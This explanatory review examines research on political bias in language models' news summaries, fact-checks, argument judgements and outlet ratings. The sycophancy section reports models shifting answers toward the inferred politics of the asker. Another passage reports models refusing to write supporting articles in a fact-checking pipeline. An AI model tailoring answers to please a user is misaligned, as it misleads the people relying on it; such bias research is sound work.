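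When given no political instruction, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the chat versions of Llama 2 and Mistral wrote articles that leaned clearly to the left of the real ones, GPT-4 most of all. *Base models*, which are trained to continue text but not to follow instructions, stayed much closer to the real articles. Google's Gemma Instruct also stayed near the centre, so training a model to follow instructions does not always produce a lean.

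Trhlik and Stenetorp took more care than most over scoring errors. They averaged two classifiers that erred in opposite directions, and found broadly the same pattern when they repeated the analysis with five language models as scorers. Subtracting the real article's score also removes any error that affects both texts equally, but not an error that affects only machine-written text. If the classifiers scored the polished style of chat models as left-wing, the chat models would seem to shift left and the base models would not, which is the pattern Trhlik and Stenetorp found.

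## Do fact-checking verdicts depend on which side a claim favours?

In controlled tests, the political side of a claim or argument has usually had a small effect on a model's verdict, and that effect has more often favoured the left. Loaded wording has generally had a larger effect. The evidence on complete fact-checking systems is weaker, because the main evaluations do not report errors separately for each side. These tests used models released in 2025 or earlier, so current ones may behave differently.

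### Why counting verdicts can mislead

Suppose a model checks 100 claims that favour the left, of which 60 are true, and 100 that favour the right, of which 40 are true. The model accepts 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, whichever side they favour.

| | Left-favouring claims | Right-favouring claims |
|---|---|---|
| True claims the model calls true | 48 of 60 | 32 of 40 |
| False claims the model calls true | 8 of 40 | 12 of 60 |
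| All claims the model calls true | 56 | 44 |

The model labels 12 more left-favouring claims true, although it treats both sides identically, because the sides differ in their *base rates*, the share of each side's claims that are true. To detect unequal treatment, a researcher has to compare *error rates*, meaning how often the model rejects each side's true claims and accepts its false ones.

Equal totals can also hide unequal treatment. If the model accepted 40% of the right's false claims instead of 20%, it would call 32 + 24 = 56 of the right's claims true, the same number as for the left. But it would be accepting false claims from the right at twice the rate of those from the left.

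Comparing overall accuracy has the same problem. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment on how readers respond to ChatGPT's fact-checks of political headlines. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, recognised 90% of the false headlines but only 15% of the true ones, because it was usually unsure about those. If these rates held for both sides, it would be right about 45 of the left's 100 claims in the example above and 60 of the right's. It would seem worse at checking the left's claims, but only because it is bad at recognising true claims and the left has more of them.

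Equal error rates do not satisfy every idea of fairness. In the table, the model calls 44 left-favouring claims false, of which 12 (27%) are actually true. It calls 56 right-favouring claims false, of which 8 (14%) are true. A left-wing reader could correctly complain that the "false" labels on their side's claims are wrong about twice as often, and a right-wing reader could correctly complain that their side gets more of these labels. Making the labels equally trustworthy for both sides would require unequal error rates.

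Base rates in real collections also depend on which claims fact-checkers choose to check. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, rated 60% of the claims in the evaluation described below "mostly false" or worse, but the share is unlikely to be that high across everything politicians say. If fact-checkers examine any doubtful statement by one party but only the most outrageous ones by the other, the second party's checked claims will be false more often, and probably easier to recognise as false. A model's error rates could then differ between the parties because one party's claims are harder to judge.

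The 2024 experiment used 40 headlines, balanced to avoid unequal base rates. Half were true, and half of both the true and the false headlines favoured Democrats. But this leaves only ten headlines in each group, so one wrong verdict changes a group's error rate by ten percentage points.

### The same fact in kinder or harsher words

A cleaner test keeps the fact and changes only the wording. *PolBiX* (Jakob, Harbecke and colleagues, 2025) does this in German by swapping words for euphemisms, which make something sound better, or dysphemisms, which make it sound worse. For example, replacing *Sozialabgaben* (social contributions) with *Zwangsabgaben* (compulsory levies) moves a sentence politically to the right, and replacing *Flüchtlinge* (refugees) with *Schutzsuchende* (people seeking protection) moves it to the left.

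The researchers collected 126 such expressions from theses, articles and Wikipedia, and GPT-4o mini generated another 450 with their counterparts. They then searched for these expressions in fact-checked claims, labelled tweets and sentences from four German news outlets, and swapped each one for its counterpart. Two annotators discarded every pair in which the swap changed the fact, which left 930 of 3,677 pairs.

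Five annotators then judged whether each new word was further left or right than the old one. They also marked words as *judgmental* if they contained an opinion, such as *Dreckschleudern* ("dirt slingers") for coal power plants. Six models each classified every version of a claim as true or false three times. A perfectly consistent model would give both versions the same verdict.

To measure departures from consistency, Jakob and colleagues fitted a logistic regression for each model. It estimates the probability p that the model calls the reworded claim true:

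p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x = β + α₁T + α₂B + α₃J₀ + α₄J₁ + α₅S

T is 1 if the original claim is true and 0 if false, and B is the model's average verdict on the original. J₀ and J₁ record whether the original and the new word are judgmental. S is −1 if the new word moves the claim left, 1 if it moves it right and 0 if neither. If α₅ is negative, the model is more likely to accept claims in left-wing wording, after allowing for the other factors.

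The published coefficients are easier to compare as odds ratios. An odds ratio of 0.36 means the odds of a "true" verdict fall to 36% of what they would otherwise be, so a claim with a 50% chance of being judged true would instead have a chance of about 26%. The "simple" prompt asked only whether the claim was true. The "objective" prompt added "Evaluate objectively and independently of opinions or political interpretation."

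| Model | Judgmental word, simple prompt | Judgmental word, objective prompt | Right instead of left wording, simple prompt | Right instead of left wording, objective prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.92 | 1.54 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.82 | 1.05 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.63 | 1.35 |
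| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.54 | – | 0.57 | – |

All six models were significantly less likely to accept a claim if it contained a judgmental word. With the simple prompt, all six were also at least slightly more likely to accept left-wing than right-wing wording, but this difference was significant only for the two Llama models.

Jakob and colleagues conclude that judgmental wording matters more than political side. This is clearly right for most of the models, but not for Maverick, where moving from left to right wording lowers the odds almost as much as adding a judgmental word. This is hard to see from the published coefficients because the left–right variable, S, runs from −1 to 1, so a change from left to right has twice the effect of the coefficient. The odds ratios in the table are for the full change from left to right.

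The combined figures also don't show that o4-mini leaned in opposite directions under different conditions. It significantly favoured left-wing wording on social topics such as migration with the simple prompt, and right-wing wording on economic topics with the objective prompt. It called only 27% of the original claims true and failed to give a valid answer more than a fifth of the time, so these results may not reflect how it judges claims in general.

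Asking for objectivity did not solve either problem. The effect of judgmental words remained significant in all five models with usable results. The political effect moved in different directions, and on economic claims Llama 3.3 went from leaning towards left-wing wording to significantly favouring right-wing wording. Maverick gave no valid answer to 92% of the prompts that asked for objectivity. Jakob and colleagues suggest that it may have been cautious because the claims came without context, but this also made it useless as a fact-checker.

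A model may be right to take judgmental words into account, because they can add a separate claim to a sentence. The word list pairs "climate crisis" with "climate hysteria", and a model that rejects a sentence about climate hysteria may be rejecting the suggestion that people are overreacting. The annotators were supposed to remove such pairs, but they were hard to identify. The second annotator rejected about a fifth of the pairs that the first had approved.

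If the facts really are the same, marking a claim down for loaded language is an error. Even if the model does this equally to both sides, a party whose politicians use more loaded words would receive more "false" verdicts for equally accurate claims.

The test may also understate the effect of political side, because the annotators often disagreed about whether a word moved a claim left or right, and random labelling errors push a measured effect towards zero. The annotators' agreement was 0.22 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their own politics could have affected the labels too, since all five scored as socially liberal and most as economically left-wing on a questionnaire.

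### Arguments with a left-wing or right-wing conclusion

A fact-checker also has to judge whether evidence supports a conclusion. *Assessing Reliability and Political Bias In LLMs' Judgements* (Gubelmann and Karray, 2025) tests language models on this skill, using arguments they can judge without knowing any disputed facts.

In one of their arguments, every Republican is a superior politician to every Democrat, Nikki Haley is a Republican and Kamala Harris is a Democrat, so Haley is the superior politician. The first premise is absurd, but the argument is valid because the conclusion follows from the premises. Replacing "superior" with "taller" in the premise makes the argument invalid. Swapping the parties and the politicians gives an argument with the same logic and a left-wing conclusion.

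Other arguments are weaker in form and closer to everyday reasoning. In one, a speaker prefers Haley because they think Republicans are more competent on immigration and foreign policy, the issues the speaker cares about most. In the left-wing version, the speaker prefers Harris and cites abortion access and healthcare. Replacing "more competent" with "less competent" makes either argument a bad one.

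Gubelmann and Karray varied the order of the sentences, the instructions and the number of solved examples in the prompt, which produced 3,216 test items in English. They built the same number in German about Swiss politics, with the Social Democrats on the left and the Swiss People's Party on the right. They tested 16 configurations of models, such as Llama 3, Gemma 2 and GPT-4o, all now old. Their bias score is

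bias = [(FP_right − FN_right) − (FP_left − FN_left)] / N

FP is the number of invalid arguments the model accepts, FN the number of valid ones it rejects, and N the number of arguments on each side. If a model wrongly accepts 100 right-wing and 150 left-wing arguments out of 1,000 each, and wrongly rejects 30 right-wing and 45 left-wing ones, the score is ((100 − 30) − (150 − 45)) / 1,000, or −3.5%. A negative score indicates a bias towards the left.

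The bias score equals the difference between the shares of right-wing and left-wing arguments that the model accepts. This is because FP minus FN is the number of arguments the model accepts minus the number that are valid, and the number of valid arguments cancels out because it is the same for both sides. This kind of raw comparison was misleading in the first example, but it is fair here because the base rates are equal.

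| Model, English arguments | No examples | 8 examples | 32 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2% | +1% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | −2% | −5% | −6% |
| Llama 3 70B | −4% | −4% | −4% |
| Llama 3 8B | −9% | −6% | −7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | −4% | +2% | −4% |
| Mistral 7B | −10% | −12% | −9% |
| Average of all configurations | −6% | −3% | −4% |

With 32 examples, the average model accepted about four more left-wing than right-wing arguments per hundred. The lean was statistically significant in most configurations, though not in GPT-4o or the smaller Gemma models. The German results showed no clear lean, averaging −3% without examples and +1% with 32. The difference may come from the language or from Swiss politics, since the German test changed both.

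GPT-4o's score of zero is weak evidence that it has no lean. The score counts only errors, so a model that makes very few can hardly score far from zero. With 32 examples, GPT-4o correctly judged 97% of the invalid and 99% of the valid English arguments. It could still show a lean on harder arguments.

The models that made mistakes were often influenced by details irrelevant to the logic. Adding the sentence "the sun rises every day" led them to reject most valid arguments when they were given no examples, a much stronger effect than the political one. Gubelmann and Karray found more bias in the strictly logical arguments (−5%) than in the everyday ones (−3%), although they had expected the opposite because everyday arguments leave more open to interpretation.

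Gubelmann and Karray replaced the politicians with chess and poker players to test whether the lean was specific to politics. Without examples, the models favoured the chess players by 7%, slightly more than they favoured the left. With 32 examples, the preference for chess players almost disappeared, while the preference for the left remained. The researchers take this as evidence that political bias is more firmly rooted in the models. The result suggests that examples correct some preferences more easily than others, but a single comparison with chess and poker players cannot show that politics is a special case.

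### Complete fact-checking systems

Real fact-checkers work with disputed facts and outside evidence. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025), the largest evaluation here, tested 15 models on claims that PolitiFact had checked between 2007 and October 2024. The models had to choose one of PolitiFact's six ratings, from "true" to "pants on fire", or an option for too little information.

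All the models judged the same 6,137 claims and received the name of the person or source behind each one. In a second round, they also received summaries of PolitiFact articles, which a search program picked from a database for their similarity to the claim. The table gives the share of claims for which each model chose PolitiFact's exact rating.

| Model | Claim only | With six PolitiFact summaries |
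|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27% | 86% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 31% | 85% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 42% | 87% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash with web search | 29% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini with web search | 61% | 84% |
| GPT-4o with web search | 77% | 92% |

A program that always answered "false" would have been right 31% of the time, more often than GPT-4o without search. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, did only slightly better on average. Web search helped OpenAI's models a great deal but did not help Gemini, which almost never cited a page.

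The summaries that improved the models' results included PolitiFact's verdicts, and the right summary was among the six for 98% of claims, so the models mostly had to find it and copy its rating. Web search offered a similar shortcut, since GPT-4o's answers linked to the exact PolitiFact article in 46% of cases. The study therefore shows that models can find and use an existing fact-check, but it provides much less evidence about how they would judge a new claim. It also treats PolitiFact's ratings as correct, so a model that copied any political bias in them would score well.

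DeVerna and colleagues found that the OpenAI models with search mostly cited reliable sources with a left-leaning audience. They placed each website on a scale from −1, for sites that only Democrats shared on Twitter, to +1, for sites that only Republicans shared. The most common score was about −0.3, which is PolitiFact's score, but the citations still leaned left when they excluded PolitiFact.

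They call this a strong liberal bias in the cited sources, but suggest it may reflect a link between accuracy and political leaning in the available sources. A site's audience is an indirect measure of its content. If Democrats share fact-checks more often than Republicans, any system that relies on fact-checking sites will seem to lean left. The choice of sources can still affect the verdict. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) reports that its fact-checking chatbots' accuracy depended partly on which websites each could use.

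DeVerna and colleagues do not compare accuracy on Democrats' and Republicans' claims, which would be the most relevant figure here. Their data would allow this comparison for claims by politicians, but many of the other claims come from Facebook posts and viral images without a clear party. A researcher would need about 1,100 false claims from each party to reliably detect a difference between a model accepting 20% of one party's false claims and 25% of the other's. PolitiFact's archive of nearly 25,000 usable claims may be large enough for this, but the researcher would still have to account for differences in how hard the parties' claims are to check.

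### When refusals do not change the verdict

Bias in an early stage of a fact-checking system does not always reach the final verdict. *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (Bakke and Heggelund, 2025) showed this with a system called HerO, using the small model Llama 3.1 8B for every step. The model first writes an imaginary fact-checking article about the claim. HerO then uses this article to search a collection of real documents, turns the results into questions and answers, and gives a verdict.

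Bakke and Heggelund ran 500 claims through the system three more times, telling the model to write an article that supported the claim, refuted it or presented both sides. When asked for a supporting article, the model refused at least once for 94 claims (18.8%), including the claim that 5G causes COVID-19. When asked for a refutation, it refused for only two (0.4%).

The supporting and refuting articles led to quite different evidence, with an overlap score of 0.42 between the two sets of documents found (1 would mean identical sets). But the overall mix of verdicts hardly changed. Asking for supporting articles raised the share of "supported" verdicts by four percentage points from the normal system's 28.4%, and lowered the share of "refuted" ones by the same amount. Asking for refuting articles changed each share by less than one point.

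These totals could hide changes in individual verdicts, because a claim that moves from "refuted" to "supported" cancels out one that moves the other way. The system's score on the standard test for this task fell from 0.518 to 0.48 with supporting articles, so the articles probably affected quality as well.

The refusals favour refuting claims over supporting them, which is not in itself a political bias. They would produce one only if one side's claims triggered more refusals, or if one side had more true claims for which the system then missed the evidence. Bakke and Heggelund did not sort the claims by political side. One published example of a refusal concerned an invented attack by the Trump administration on the singer Billie Eilish, so the refusals do not protect only one side.

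### Which outlets do models believe?

Models sometimes judge a claim by where it was published, so how they rate news outlets can also affect a verdict. In *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, Neves, Jakob and Schmitt (2026) asked three models to rate the credibility of 27 American and 20 German outlets. They compared the answers with expert ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check and with public surveys that separate respondents by politics.

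The table shows the rank correlations for the American outlets. A value of 1 means that two groups ranked the outlets in the same order, 0 means that their orders are unrelated, and −1 means that one order is the reverse of the other.

| | Experts | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.08 | −0.04 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.81 | 0.36 | −0.05 | −0.24 |
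| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.14 | −0.01 |
| Experts | – | 0.72 | 0.77 | −0.47 |

The models agreed more with Democrats than with Republicans, but the experts did so by a wider margin. Neves and colleagues therefore suggest that the models may appear to prefer the left because their views are close to expert opinion. Whether this counts as bias depends on whether the experts are right. If they are, a model that gave Democrats' and Republicans' views equal weight would be less accurate.

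The models may have memorised the expert ratings. GPT-OSS mentioned Media Bias/Fact Check or AllSides in 1.8% of its explanations, and Llama did so a few times. A model can also repeat a memorised rating without naming its source, so these counts probably understate how often this happens.

The correlations with the public are less trustworthy than those with the experts. If a model ranks outlets much as the experts do, and the experts rank them much as independents do, the model's ranking should also resemble that of independents. The published correlations for the first two pairs imply a correlation of at least 0.24 for the third, but all three models are below that. The likely reason is that Neves and colleagues asked the models to use a different scale for each comparison, and the models ordered the outlets differently on the two scales. A model's rating of an outlet may therefore depend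 heavily on how the question is worded. With only 27 outlets, Llama's negative correlation with Republicans could also be due to chance.

For German outlets, the models again agreed closely with the experts on credibility (0.86 to 0.93). Their agreement with the public varied and was not always strongest on the left. Llama's ratings were closer to those of the "liberal right" group than to those of either left-wing group.

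### Would the verdict change with the speaker?

None of these tests shows whether the verdict changes when the same claim comes from a politician of the other party. DeVerna and colleagues named the speaker in every prompt but did not test the same claim with a different name, so a model could have been stricter with one party's politicians without the study detecting it.

The work closest to this question is *From Leniency to Suspicion* (2026), which examines how post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, changes whose claims fact-checking models accept. It warns against using the results to rank people's credibility. Partisan text in a model's earlier training may also affect which misinformation it detects.

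Experiments on tone give some reason to expect that verdicts depend on which side a claim favours. Elbouanani and colleagues found that changing only the politician's name in a sentence can change whether a model classifies it as positive or negative. The differences between political camps were greater in larger models, so greater capability may not remove them. But judging tone is a different task from judging truth, and a model that rates sentences about a politician more positively will not necessarily be more likely to rate that politician's claims as true.

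In a test that changes the speaker, too, the new name could make a true claim false, as with "my government raised the minimum wage". It is also reasonable for a model that knows nothing else about a claim to trust a speaker with a good record more than one who often says false things. Using invented politicians who differ only in party would remove the personal record, but the model could still judge them by their party's record.

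The clearest test would give the model enough evidence to settle the claim. Suppose two prompts include the official record of a senate vote and the same claim that the senate voted 21 to 18 to raise the minimum wage, but one attributes the claim to a Democrat and the other to a Republican. The speaker's party does not affect whether the claim is true, so any consistent difference in the verdicts would be bias.

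## Do a model's stated opinions or its training explain its slant on news tasks?

A model's stated opinions are a poor guide to how it handles news. Most large models give left-leaning answers to political questions, but how far left depends on the test, and adding one sentence about the person asking can move their answers to the right of centre. The few studies that compare a model's opinions with its writing find little connection. Training on partisan text can shift both, but the main evidence for this comes from older models.

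Models that agree with left-wing statements may not produce left-leaning summaries and fact-checks. The usual argument that they do assumes that this agreement reveals left-wing views and that those views carry over into news tasks. But a questionnaire may not measure anything stable, and a model that favours higher taxes when asked may still report a debate about taxes evenly.

### What does a questionnaire measure?

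The Political Compass Test, which many of these studies use, has 62 statements, each with four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". It converts the answers into an economic score from −10 (left) to 10 (right) and a social score from −10 (libertarian) to 10 (authoritarian). In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave the test to eight models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families in 14 languages. They tested each model with 300 combinations of language, instructions, answer format and order of options.

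The test's scoring rule is secret, so researchers reconstructed it by submitting 372 sets of random answers to its website. Only 18 statements affect the economic score, so each of those answers can change it substantially. Another 43 affect the social score, and one affects neither. If a model answered at random, its economic score would have a standard deviation of about two points (a variance of 3.91). A score of −2 from a single run is therefore very weak evidence of a left-wing position.

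Averaging over many versions of the test removes most of this noise, and the larger models still scored in the libertarian left. Gemma 3 12B had an average economic score of −2.7. Changing the language often moved scores by 0.5 to 0.8 points, which is too little to cancel that lean.

A score near zero doesn't show that a model is moderate. The smallest Gemma model scored close to the centre only because its answers leaned left half the time and right the other half, as random answers would.

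Even the models that clearly leaned left did not do so on everything. Of the largest Gemma model's economic answers, 71% leaned left and the rest leaned right. An average score therefore cannot predict which way a model will lean on a particular subject. The browser summaries also varied by subject, moving left on immigration but right on Israel and the Middle East.

The answer format matters too. When Qwen models reasoned at length before choosing an answer, their economic scores were 1.9 points further left than in the plain multiple-choice test, though only 12 prompts per model were similar enough to compare. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) warns that multiple-choice results may also reflect a tendency to agree with any statement, so it tests open-ended answers too. Similarly, when Debevc and colleagues told models to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter", agreement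 with a statement of racial superiority rose by 1.3 steps on the four-step scale.

### Who seems to be asking?

Models also adjust their answers to the person asking, a tendency known as *sycophancy*. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, tested how much this affects the results of political questionnaires. They asked six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the 500 questions from American surveys on which Democrats and Republicans differ most. They then checked whether each model's answers were closer to Democrats' or Republicans'.

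| Who the prompt said was asking | Questions on which the model was closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| Nobody in particular | 70–77% |
| A progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| A conservative Republican | 14–43% |

The last result came from adding the sentence "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." A model could interpret this as a request to answer like a conservative Republican. But role-play is probably not the whole explanation, because naming researchers at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, also moved the answers to the right, by a smaller amount.

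The Republican sentence had a much larger effect than the Democratic one. Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that the models already treat an unidentified asker as someone who wants a left-wing answer. They asked the models which answer the asker wanted to hear. The models named the Democratic answer 75% of the time when given no identity, compared with 87% for a progressive asker and 19% for a conservative one. This fits the explanation, but a model might also name the Democratic answer because it rates that answer best.

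As further evidence, they report that the models furthest left at the start moved furthest right, with a correlation of 0.80. This adds little, because the shift is the difference between a model's two scores, so any random error that makes its starting point look further left also makes its shift to the right look larger. The correlation is also based on only six models.

The experiment shows that a questionnaire score describes how a model answers a certain kind of asker. A browser's summary button usually gives the model no information about the reader's politics, so the model has less to adapt to. Chatbots that remember past conversations could have more, but when Minici and colleagues told models that the reader was left-wing or right-wing, the outlets the models cited did not change significantly.

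### Why did two large tests in 2026 disagree about GPT?

In June 2026 the Washington Post tested the models behind six chatbots on controversial political questions. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 70%. Even Grok and Gab's Arya, which their makers present as conservative alternatives, leaned left more often than right. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave arguments from both sides in 93% of its answers.

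*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026), a Swedish study of similar models, found no such lean in GPT. It combined each of 107 policy proposals, mostly from online voter guides to the 2026 Swedish election, with 77 writing tasks, such as a blog post, a speech or a policy brief. Each task had a neutral version, one that asked for support and one that asked for opposition. Six models wrote 148,302 texts, and Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled each one by how far it supported the proposal.

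The table shows, for the neutral prompts, the number of proposals on which at least half of a model's texts were of the same type.

| Model | Entirely supportive | Mostly supportive | Neutral or balanced | No type reached half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 0 | 31 | 55 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 38 | 0 | 11 | 58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 0 | 43 | 37 |
| Mistral Large | 31 | 0 | 22 | 54 |
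| GPT Chat Latest | 2 | 5 | 77 | 23 |
| Grok 4.3 | 50 | 0 | 9 | 48 |

"Supportive" here means in favour of the proposal, whether left-wing or right-wing. Some of the support probably comes from the prompts. One example of a "neutral" prompt asks for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro. Such wording may be why no model opposed any proposal in most of its texts. On average, the models other than Grok supported both a third legal gender and the repeal of Sweden's Gender Recognition Act, although these proposals are politically opposed.

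Grok stood out on migration, crime and gender. On a scale from −2 (against) to 2 (for), it scored 1.22 on making health and school staff report undocumented migrants, while the other five models averaged −0.03. It was also the only model whose texts opposed a third legal gender on average. Its makers may have made it more conservative without making it right-wing, since Grok could be to the right of its competitors and still lean left in the Post's test.

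Bruinsma and colleagues also compared the texts with the positions of Sweden's eight parliamentary parties. All six models were closest to the centre-left Social Democrats, but the differences between parties were not statistically significant. The measure, which is the average distance between a model's score and a party's position, also favours moderate parties. Party positions are always −2, −1, 1 or 2, so a model that scored a neutral 0 on every proposal would be closest to the party that took the fewest strong positions, whatever that party's politics.

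The two tests differ in many ways that could affect their results. According to AInauten's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, the Post limited answers to 30 words, which leaves little room for an opposing argument, though Gemini usually included one. The Swedish texts could be many times longer. The two teams also used different questions, languages and labels, and possibly different versions of GPT.

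The country may matter as well. Bruinsma and colleagues note that all the models leaned towards the Democrats in a similar test with American issues. Their own results are provisional because two people had not finished checking a set of 540 of Gemini's labels.

### Does a model's opinion predict what it writes?

The clearest comparison comes from Yoo and Shin's study, in which GPT-4o nearly always chose left-wing statements but wrote about as many right-leaning articles as left-leaning ones. Across the seven models they tested, the correlation between choosing left-wing statements and favouring a left-wing minority in articles was only 0.07. Seven models are too few to rule out a moderate connection, but there is no sign of a strong one.

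*Through the LLM Looking Glass* (Kennedy, Imani and colleagues, 2025) had seven small open models write articles about 1,000 American political topics. For each topic, a model wrote a Democratic article, a Republican article and one with no political instruction. It then picked the one it preferred, without being told how they differed. When given only the two partisan articles, the models picked the Democratic one from 52% of the time (Cohere's Command R) to 76% of the time (Microsoft's Phi-4).

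When the neutral article was also available, they picked it only 28% to 39% of the time. In a similar test with economic news, they identified the neutral article with 68% to 85% accuracy but preferred it in only 27% to 40% of cases. A model can apparently tell which text is least slanted and still pick a slanted one, so a prompt for "the best" summary could give very different results from a prompt for "the least biased" one.

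Each model chose between articles it had written itself, so it may have preferred the Democratic article because it writes Republican ones less well, not because of the politics. People checked whether the articles expressed the intended view, but only on the economic topics, where the sides were socialist and capitalist.

The preferences also depended on which other articles were available. Llama split almost evenly between the two partisan articles (54% to 46%), but when a neutral article was added, it chose the Democratic one 49% of the time and the Republican one only 17%. A stable political opinion would not obviously produce this change.

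*Left, Right, or Center?*, which had nine models label 12,000 news articles, also compared how the models label news with how they write it. Kennedy and colleagues had the same models summarise another 1,000 articles under four instructions: to be faithful to the source, centrist, left-leaning or right-leaning. Gemini 3 Pro then labelled every summary. The table shows how often its label matched the instruction or, for faithful summaries, the article's own label.

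| Model | Faithful | Left | Centrist | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.6% | 84.5% | 97.4% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 40.9% | 51.9% | 95.2% | 32.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43.5% | 64.4% | 95.2% | 52.7% |
| GPT-5 | 43.1% | 88.8% | 93.6% | 60.5% |
| Grok 4 | 44.2% | 95.3% | 92.4% | 83.4% |

Models that were better at recognising slant were not necessarily better at writing it. Grok 4 labelled articles less accurately than Claude, GPT-5 or Gemini, but it was the best at following instructions to write left- or right-leaning summaries. When a summary did not lean the way it was meant to, Gemini 3 Pro usually labelled it as centre and rarely as the opposite side.

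The researchers call this pattern "center-collapse" and find it in both tasks. For the faithful summaries, much of it could come from Gemini 3 Pro's labelling. When Gemini labelled news articles directly, its F1 score was only 0.43, so even perfectly faithful summaries might have matched the articles' labels only about 43% of the time. The low scores in the "Faithful" column are therefore not good evidence that the models changed anything.

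When told to write left- or right-leaning summaries, all five commercial models did worse with the right-leaning ones. Gemini 3 Pro recognised the slant in only 32% of DeepSeek's right-leaning summaries. Gemini may be worse at recognising right-wing slant, but it recognised it in 83% of Grok's, so this is unlikely to be the whole reason for DeepSeek's low score. Some models do seem to be worse at writing right-leaning news. That may help to explain why the smaller models preferred their own Democratic articles, but it doesn't show that a model leans left when nobody asks for a slant.

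Kennedy and colleagues conclude that safety training strongly shapes how models frame politics, perhaps by rewarding cautious language. This is a conjecture, because they did not compare versions of a model with and without that training.

### What happens when researchers train a model on partisan text?

A model could acquire a political lean in *pretraining*, when it learns to predict text from huge collections of writing, or in the later training that turns it into an assistant.

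The best-known experiment on the first stage comes from an old paper, *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023). Feng, Park and colleagues continued the pretraining of two early models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six collections of text: news articles from left, centre and right outlets, and posts from left-wing, non-political and right-wing Reddit forums. Left-wing text generally moved a model's Political Compass scores to the left, and right-wing text moved them to the right. The largest change they highlight was in RoBERTa, whose social score went from 2.97 to −3.03 after training on left-wing Reddit posts. Most changes were much smaller, and more training did not push the models to the extremes.

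They then trained the original RoBERTa and four partisan versions to detect misinformation, using the same fact-checked examples. Overall accuracy hardly differed, at 88.8% for the original, 88.6% and 87.8% for the versions trained on left-wing news and Reddit posts, and 86.5% and 86.0% for the right-wing versions.

But the versions made different mistakes. Those trained on left-wing text were better at catching misinformation from right-wing outlets and worse at catching it from left-wing ones, and the reverse was true of those trained on right-wing text. For example, the original model recognized two items as false, but both right-wing versions accepted the one about Donald Trump's crime claims, and both left-wing versions accepted the one about Bernie Sanders and water prices in Flint, Michigan.

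This is good evidence that partisan training text can bias a fact-checking model, but not that the model's opinions cause the bias. The training text changed both the questionnaire answers and the verdicts, so one need not have caused the other. A model trained on a lot of right-wing news may have learned to treat that style of writing as normal, whatever it answers about taxes or abortion.

Later work casts doubt on whether changing a model's stated opinions reliably changes how it does other tasks. Debevc and colleagues prompted newer models to take a political role, such as "libertarian left", and had them detect hate speech in examples from the dataset that Feng and colleagues had also used. The roles could move a model across most of the political compass, with Gemma 3 12B's economic score ranging from −7.4 to 6.9, but they mattered less for detecting hate speech than the model's size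 or which group the speech attacked. However, prompting a model with a role differs from training it, and neither study tested news summaries.

A model's stated opinions are also easy to change by training. Mind Matters (2024) reports that the researcher David Rozado moved a model to a chosen political position using only modest computing power and a small amount of tailored text. A company could therefore change a model's questionnaire score without necessarily changing how it summarises an article.

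### Do reward models favour the left?

In the later stage of training, developers often use a *reward model*, a separate model that gives each answer a score. To build one, they show it many pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one. A standard formula turns the scores r of two answers into a probability that people would prefer answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

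The reward model learns scores that make these probabilities fit the human choices. The developers then train the language model to write answers that score highly. If the reward model scores a summary that calls a wage rise "long-overdue" 0.2 points higher than the same summary without the phrase, the formula gives only a 55% chance that people would prefer the version with the phrase. But training rewards the phrase every time it appears, so even a small preference could make the language model use it more.

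Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, tested whether reward models have a political lean. They used GPT-3.5 to write 13,855 pairs of left- and right-leaning statements on the same topics. Three publicly available reward models all gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average. This could help explain an earlier finding they cite, that models move to the left between pretraining and the finished version.

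The people who picked the better answers might have been left-leaning. To remove this influence, the researchers trained new reward models only to prefer true statements to false ones. They used three models of different sizes and four collections of facts, covering science, common misconceptions, Wikipedia entries and everyday knowledge. They also removed the examples about politics, which made up 2% of one collection and less than 1% of the others.

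In 11 of the 12 combinations, the resulting reward model still scored the left-leaning statements higher. Larger models usually had a stronger lean. Left-leaning statements scored higher on topics such as energy and labour unions, but right-leaning ones scored higher on taxes.

Fulay and colleagues could not find the cause of the left lean. A simple model that saw only short runs of words reproduced it for just one of the four collections, so shared wording, such as more uses of "not" in both false and right-leaning statements, does not seem to explain the other three. The political statements, which GPT-3.5 wrote, may be part of the reason. If the left-leaning ones were more accurate or more precise, a reward model trained on truth would score them higher without any political preference. The lean could also come from pretraining.

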